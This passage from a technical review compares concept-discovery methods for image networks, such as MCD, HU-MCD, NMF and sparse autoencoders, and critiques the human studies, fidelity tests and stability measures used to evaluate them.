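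The measure also doesn't depend on which activations occur. The eye $(1,0,1)$ and the mouth $(0,1,1)$ rebuild all four example images exactly, so they account for the whole score under the head $(2,1,0)$. Yet this head has a part $(1,1,-1)$ perpendicular to both concepts, so $\eta_c$ is only $1 - 3/5 = 0.4$. A value of 1 guarantees that the leftover part has no effect on the logit, but lower values are harder to interpret.

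Completeness also varies with how the network was trained. For the class "beach wagon", five concepts reached a completeness of 0.89 on a ResNet-50 with its original weights and 0.49 on one trained with an improved procedure. Across the ten classes, 30 concepts covered less of the class weights in the second network than three concepts did in the first.

A removal test gives better evidence for dropping PCA's requirement that concepts be perpendicular. Vielhaben and colleagues removed the image regions assigned to each concept, filled the gaps from the surrounding pixels, and measured how accuracy changed with the share of pixels removed. Accuracy stopped falling after the first concept with PCA and with a version of MCD that forces the subspaces to be perpendicular, because these methods had put nearly everything relevant into one concept. For example, in a picture of a golden retriever,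 they didn't separate the head from the fur, but ordinary MCD did.

### Making subspaces recognisable

A subspace is harder to show to people than a direction. MCD ranks images by the length of $V_j u_j$, which measures how strongly the concept is present but doesn't show which of its roughly 44 dimensions are involved. If one concept contained the whole plane of eyes and mouths, the eye-only image $(2,0,2)$ and the mouth-only image $(0,2,2)$ would have the same length and could both appear among its best examples. Length is also the same for opposite signs, so two images that differ from the average in opposite ways could rank equally.

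Vielhaben and colleagues deliberately did not try to make the concepts easier to understand, because they worried that doing so would make the network look more interpretable than it is. They did not test the concepts on people.

Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025) tested them in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* and proposed a fix, HU-MCD. It divides 400 images per class into segments with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a network trained on human-drawn masks to outline objects. Each segment yields one activation vector, and clustering and PCA then proceed as in MCD.

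Like ACE, HU-MCD runs pieces of an image through the network, but without grey padding or stretching. It passes a mask through the layers along with the image, and each layer discards values that depend only on the hidden area. The original version of this technique pads the visible region with averages of its edge pixels. SAM's outlines are so tight that this padding could erase the shape of a small object such as a tyre. HU-MCD therefore starts masking after the first convolution, which lets a narrow band of the surroundings through. It also shrinks any mask that covers more than a quarter of the image, so that a background segment doesn't reveal the outline of the object in front of it.

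#### The human study

Grobrügge and colleagues asked 41 people to match highlighted regions to concepts from the ten classes used in the MCD experiments, in a test much like Zhang and colleagues'.

| | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 70.2% | 42.9% | 31.2% |
| Concepts people called recognisable | 67.1% | 45.7% | 50.3% |
| Recognisable and given a distinct name | 61.0% | 37.8% | 38.4% |
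| Similarity of names for the same concept | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Similarity of names for different concepts | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

People called half of MCD's concepts recognisable but matched fewer than a third of the regions correctly. Grobrügge and colleagues explain that MCD's concepts for a class were too similar to tell apart, which fits how similar their names were. The study required at least five MCD concepts per class, slightly more than MCD needed on average in the earlier experiment, which may have produced some of the near-duplicates.

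The gap between HU-MCD and MCD is large enough to be convincing, even though each person answered only five questions per method. Its cause is less clear. People saw sharply outlined objects for HU-MCD and blocky regions enlarged from a 7×7 grid for MCD, and the clean outlines could have helped them match regions even if HU-MCD's subspaces were no better. Showing MCD's concepts with SAM's outlines would test whether the gap comes from the outlines or the subspaces.

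The study also didn't include an NMF method. We can't tell from the two studies whether NMF, which scored 74% in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, is easier to understand than HU-MCD, which scored 70%, because the questions differed. Zhang and colleagues used only the five most important concepts of each class, whereas Grobrügge and colleagues drew five at random from the top ten and let people choose up to three answers or none.

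#### Fidelity

The supplement to *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025) lists 11 to 20 concepts per class, with completeness between 0.65 and 0.79. In tests on 500 images, removing the most important concepts first reduced accuracy faster with HU-MCD than with MCD or ACE. When concepts were added back, HU-MCD performed about as well as MCD or better, and ACE performed close to a random ordering.

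Part of this advantage comes from the masking. When Grobrügge and colleagues filled the hidden areas with grey instead, HU-MCD did worse on both tests, whether or not they also cropped and stretched the segments. They followed the original implementations of ACE and MCD, so the three methods may have differed in how they removed regions as well as in which regions they chose. On Kumar and Ahuja's linear test, which removes nothing, HU-MCD did better than MCD only when both had few concepts.

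Segmentation also limits what HU-MCD can find. *ConceptScope* (2025) points out that HU-MCD tends to return objects and large parts, such as "airplane", "airplane tail" and "sky", and struggles with textures, colours and subtypes. This is because an outline can separate a plane from the sky but can't separate the plane's colour from its shape. *ConceptScope* is wrong to say that HU-MCD has no formal way to relate a concept to a class, since HU-MCD computes each concept's share of the class weights. *ConceptScope* uses a sparse autoencoder, which found "commercial airplanes", "military aircraft", "landing" and "flying" as separate concepts.

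### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network with an encoder, which computes concept scores from an activation vector, and a decoder, which rebuilds the vector from the scores:

$$u = \tau\big(E(a - b) + h\big), \qquad \hat{a} = Vu + b .$$

Training adjusts the matrices $E$ and $V$ and the offsets $b$ and $h$ to make $\hat{a}$ close to $a$. The columns of $V$ are the concepts, and people often call the whole set a dictionary. The function $\tau$ makes the scores non-negative and helps keep most of them at zero. The main types of SAE do this differently:

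- A standard SAE applies a ReLU and adds a penalty on the sum of the scores to the training loss.
- A TopK SAE keeps the $K$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero.
- A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each concept and sets scores below it to zero.

Unlike NMF, an SAE allows negative numbers in its concepts, and it computes the scores of a new image in one step instead of solving an optimisation problem. This is fast but less accurate. For example, an encoder that takes the eye score from the first channel and the mouth score from the second scores all four example images correctly. But for the image $(3,0,1)$, it gives the eye a score of 3 and rebuilds the image as $(3,0,3)$, with a squared error of 4. NMF finds the best score, 2, which has a squared error of 2.

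SAEs also differ from NMF in scale. NMF usually has 10 to 25 concepts per class, whereas an SAE often has more concepts than the layer has channels and shares them between all classes. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel and colleagues used 10,240 concepts for a layer with 2,048 channels, five times as many. They trained in small batches on all 1.28 million ImageNet training images, which give about 60 million activation vectors for a 7×7 grid. With so many concepts, perfect reconstruction would be trivial without the limit on how many can be active.

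The choice of $\tau$ affects which concepts an SAE can find. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) shows that each ReLU or JumpReLU unit is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it suits concepts that such a boundary can separate from everything else. TopK units compete with each other and can handle some concepts that a flat boundary can't isolate. But a TopK SAE activates the same number of units for every input, which is appropriate only if all concepts have the same number of dimensions. If fur needs 40 dimensions and a stripe needs one, no single value of $K$ suits both. MCD avoids this problem by estimating the dimension of each concept separately.

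### Different dictionaries from the same data

SAEs can return very different concepts from one training run to the next. Barez and colleagues list this among the known failure modes of SAEs. Fel and colleagues trained each method four times with different random seeds and again averaged the cosine similarity of the best-matching pairs of concepts. For TopK SAEs on DINOv2, a vision transformer, the average was 0.54. They interpret a value of about 0.5 as meaning that half of the concepts return and half are new, but an average of 0.54 could also arise if every concept's direction had turned by 57 degrees.

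Their remedy, the archetypal SAE, requires each concept to be a weighted average of real activations. Because averaging over millions of rows is impractical, they first reduce the data to 32,000 k-means centroids, the rows of a matrix $C$, and then set

$$V^{\top} = PC + \Lambda .$$

The entries of $P$ are non-negative and each row sums to 1. $\Lambda$ is zero in the strict version and allows small departures from the averages in the relaxed version.

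The table combines two experiments. The first two columns of numbers describe dictionaries of 2,000 concepts for DINOv2, with 90% of the scores at zero. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the activations that the concepts reconstruct. The last column comes from a test on a ResNet, a convolutional network.

| Method | $R^2$, DINOv2 | Similarity between runs, DINOv2 | Objects detected correctly, ResNet |
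|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | – | – | 76.2% |
| PCA | – | – | 82.9% |
| Convex-NMF | 0.555 | 0.933 | 75.8% |
| Semi-NMF | 0.674 | 0.925 | 83.3% |
| Standard SAE | 0.839 | 0.710 | 81.7% |
| TopK SAE | 0.895 | 0.542 | 81.5% |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0.899 | 0.539 | 79.9% |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.893 | 0.927 | 96.0% |

On DINOv2, the relaxed version reconstructs about as well as the TopK SAE and is as stable as the two NMF variants. Some of that stability may come from the initialization. In the published pseudocode, $P$ starts as an identity matrix and $\Lambda$ as zero, so each concept begins at one of the centroids. If the four runs used the same centroids, they began with identical dictionaries. NMF runs that all start from an SVD have the same problem.

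The archetypal dictionary is also concentrated in fewer directions. Its stable rank, a rough count of the directions that account for most of a matrix's magnitude, was 5.9, compared with 142 for the TopK SAE. This concentration could make the dictionary look more stable than it is, as with k-means and NMF in Fel and colleagues' 2023 comparison.

Stability doesn't make a concept correct either. If the example images included only mixtures of eyes and mouths, no weighted average of them could be a pure eye, so the strict version would reliably return mixtures.

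#### Tests on convolutional networks

For the test in the last column, Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects, such as gems, drawn from a set of 9 to 20. They gave each method as many concepts as there were objects, and checked how well the best concept for each object predicted whether that object was in a collage. If the objects were equally common, always answering "absent" would be right 56% to 80% of the time, so most of the methods did only moderately well. The archetypal SAE's 96% is a clear improvement. K-means was unlikely to do well because it can assign only one concept to a collage of four objects. The test omits ordinary NMF, although the ResNet's activations should allow it. The test also differs from normal use, where nobody knows the number of concepts and an SAE has thousands.

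A second test measured how closely each class's weights matched the nearest concept. For the ResNet, the average similarity was about 0.62 for the relaxed archetypal SAE and 0.23 to 0.33 for the TopK SAE, depending on the dictionary size. For ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, the largest dictionaries scored 0.56 for the archetypal SAE and 0.17 for the TopK SAE. But a dictionary containing copies of the class weights would get a perfect score. The archetypal SAE's score for the ResNet was almost the same with 512 concepts as with 32,000. With 512 concepts for 1,000 classes, many classes must share their nearest concept, so the score doesn't show that the SAE finds a direction for each class.

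### Concept cones

*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* offers a common way to picture methods with non-negative scores. Everything that the concepts can rebuild lies in the cone

$$\{\,V\alpha : \alpha \ge 0\,\}.$$

The cone for the eye and mouth directions is the wedge between them. It contains all four example images but not $(3,0,1)$. NMF maps that image to the nearest point in the wedge, while an SAE's encoder may map it to a point farther away.

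The paper applies this picture too widely by including PCA and k-means. PCA scores can be negative, so its concepts span a whole plane instead of a wedge. K-means can rebuild only its centroids, which are a few points inside the cone. The picture does suit NMF, semi-NMF and SAEs. It also suggests testing whether an SAE has found a human-labelled concept by checking whether the concept's direction lies in or near the SAE's cone.

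This test is misleading on its own because if random directions outnumber the channels by well over two to one, their cone almost always fills the whole space and so contains every possible concept. The paper found a related effect in ResNet-50 when it compared TopK SAEs with concept bottleneck models, which learn from labelled concepts. On ImageNet, the trained SAE's cone covered 17% of the squared length of the labelled concepts' directions, while an untrained SAE's cone covered 87%.

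Other measures favoured the trained SAE. Its scores predicted those of the labelled concepts with an $R^2$ of 0.71, compared with 0.32 for an untrained SAE. On the CUB bird photographs the gap was smaller (0.96 against 0.85), so a high $R^2$ there is weak evidence of what the SAE learned. The most active SAE units overlapped little with the most active labelled concepts on both datasets, with F1 scores of 0.14 and 0.09. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of reported matches that are correct with the share of true matches found. None of the six types of SAE was best on every measure.

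These results give some evidence that SAEs trained on a convolutional network capture information about labelled concepts, but little evidence that single units correspond to those concepts, which matters to anyone who looks at one unit at a time. The paper recommends about twice as many units as channels, because larger dictionaries covered the labelled concepts only slightly better and spread each concept over more units.

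### Are the units interpretable?

Large dictionaries can contain very specific concepts. Among 16,000 concepts for DINOv2, Fel and colleagues found one that responded to the shadows of dogs and another that responded to barbers but not their clients. Thousands of units are too many to inspect by hand, so two 2026 studies, both on transformers, tried to automate the evaluation.

#### Changing one attribute at a time

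In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched units to attributes that people had labelled. A unit matches an attribute well if the images that activate it are the ones labelled with that attribute. An attribute such as a striped belly may be spread over several units, for instance one for stripes and one for bellies, so they allowed combinations of up to three units.

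A match could still be a coincidence, since a unit for water would match webbed feet. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to edit photographs so that only one attribute changed, such as a bird's breast going from solid to spotted. In a second set of pairs, they removed an object from a scene. Their score is

$$T = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}},$$

where $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in the units matched to the new attribute and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the change in those matched to the old one. Units count as either on or off. If the "spotted" units switch on in 60% of the pairs and the "solid" units switch off in 50%, the score is $0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1$.

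Klotz and colleagues trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 units on activations from the image models CLIP and DINOv2. For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP activations from the bird photographs, larger SAEs matched the labels better up to 2,048 units, but the response to edits peaked at a small size and then fell sharply. Some of the improved matches were therefore probably coincidental. They recommend moderate sizes, although the response to edits fell much less for JumpReLU SAEs. All the SAEs matched the labels less well than linear classifiers trained on the same activations, so the activations contained attribute information that the SAE units didn't isolate.

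The method can't score a unit on a concept that nobody labelled, so it loses one of the main advantages of unsupervised extraction. Its strength is that it passes a basic check, since the score fell to nearly zero for untrained SAEs and for random activations, while the monosemanticity score, a popular measure of how similar a unit's top images are, hardly changed.

#### Automated interpretability scores

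Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, used language models in place of people:

1. Divide each image into a 4×4 grid and have a model describe every square in words.
2. Show a language model the descriptions for five images that strongly activate a unit, with the unit's activation in each square, and ask what the unit detects.
3. Give a language model this explanation and the descriptions of ten new images, five that strongly activate the unit and five random ones, and ask it to predict the activations.
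4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

Chiaburu and colleagues tested 27 combinations of three types of SAE, three transformers and three datasets. The reconstruction $R^2$ ranged from 0.89 to 0.99, while the average interpretability score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. This shows that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a high score, but it doesn't confirm a trade-off between reconstruction and interpretability, as they say it does. In a trade-off, SAEs with better reconstruction would tend to have lower scores, but Chiaburu and colleagues found no strong correlation between the two. On DINOv2, one type of SAE combined an $R^2$ of at least 0.98 with some of the highest scores, 0.35 to 0.43.

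Among the other measures, only three pairs correlated strongly, and two of those correlated in the opposite direction from what Chiaburu and colleagues expected. The monosemanticity score and the automated score were unrelated. Given how the monosemanticity score performed in Klotz and colleagues' check, this isn't strong evidence against the automated score.

A low automated score may reflect a problem with the method rather than the unit. A written description loses visual detail, and a fixed grid can split an object. The explanations often used generic words, and scores for the same units ranged from 0.20 to 0.35 depending on the language model. The score does carry some information, since shuffling the descriptions reduced it to about zero.

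Chiaburu and colleagues also compared the score with 16 people's answers. Across 14 images, the two had a correlation of 0.62 (confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). The comparison covered only two units, for branches and water, both easy to put into words. The language model outscored the average person on both (0.66 against 0.51 for branches, and 0.88 against 0.63 for water). People may therefore find some units even harder to use than the automated scores suggest.

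It's also hard to say whether 0.43 is good or bad without a score for single channels or semi-NMF directions on the same networks. A fairer test could add SAE units to Colin and colleagues' experiment, in which people recognised NMF directions in ResNet-50 more easily than single channels. Barez and colleagues list transfer beyond transformers as an open problem, and the interpretability results from CLIP, DINOv2 and similar models may not hold for convolutional networks.
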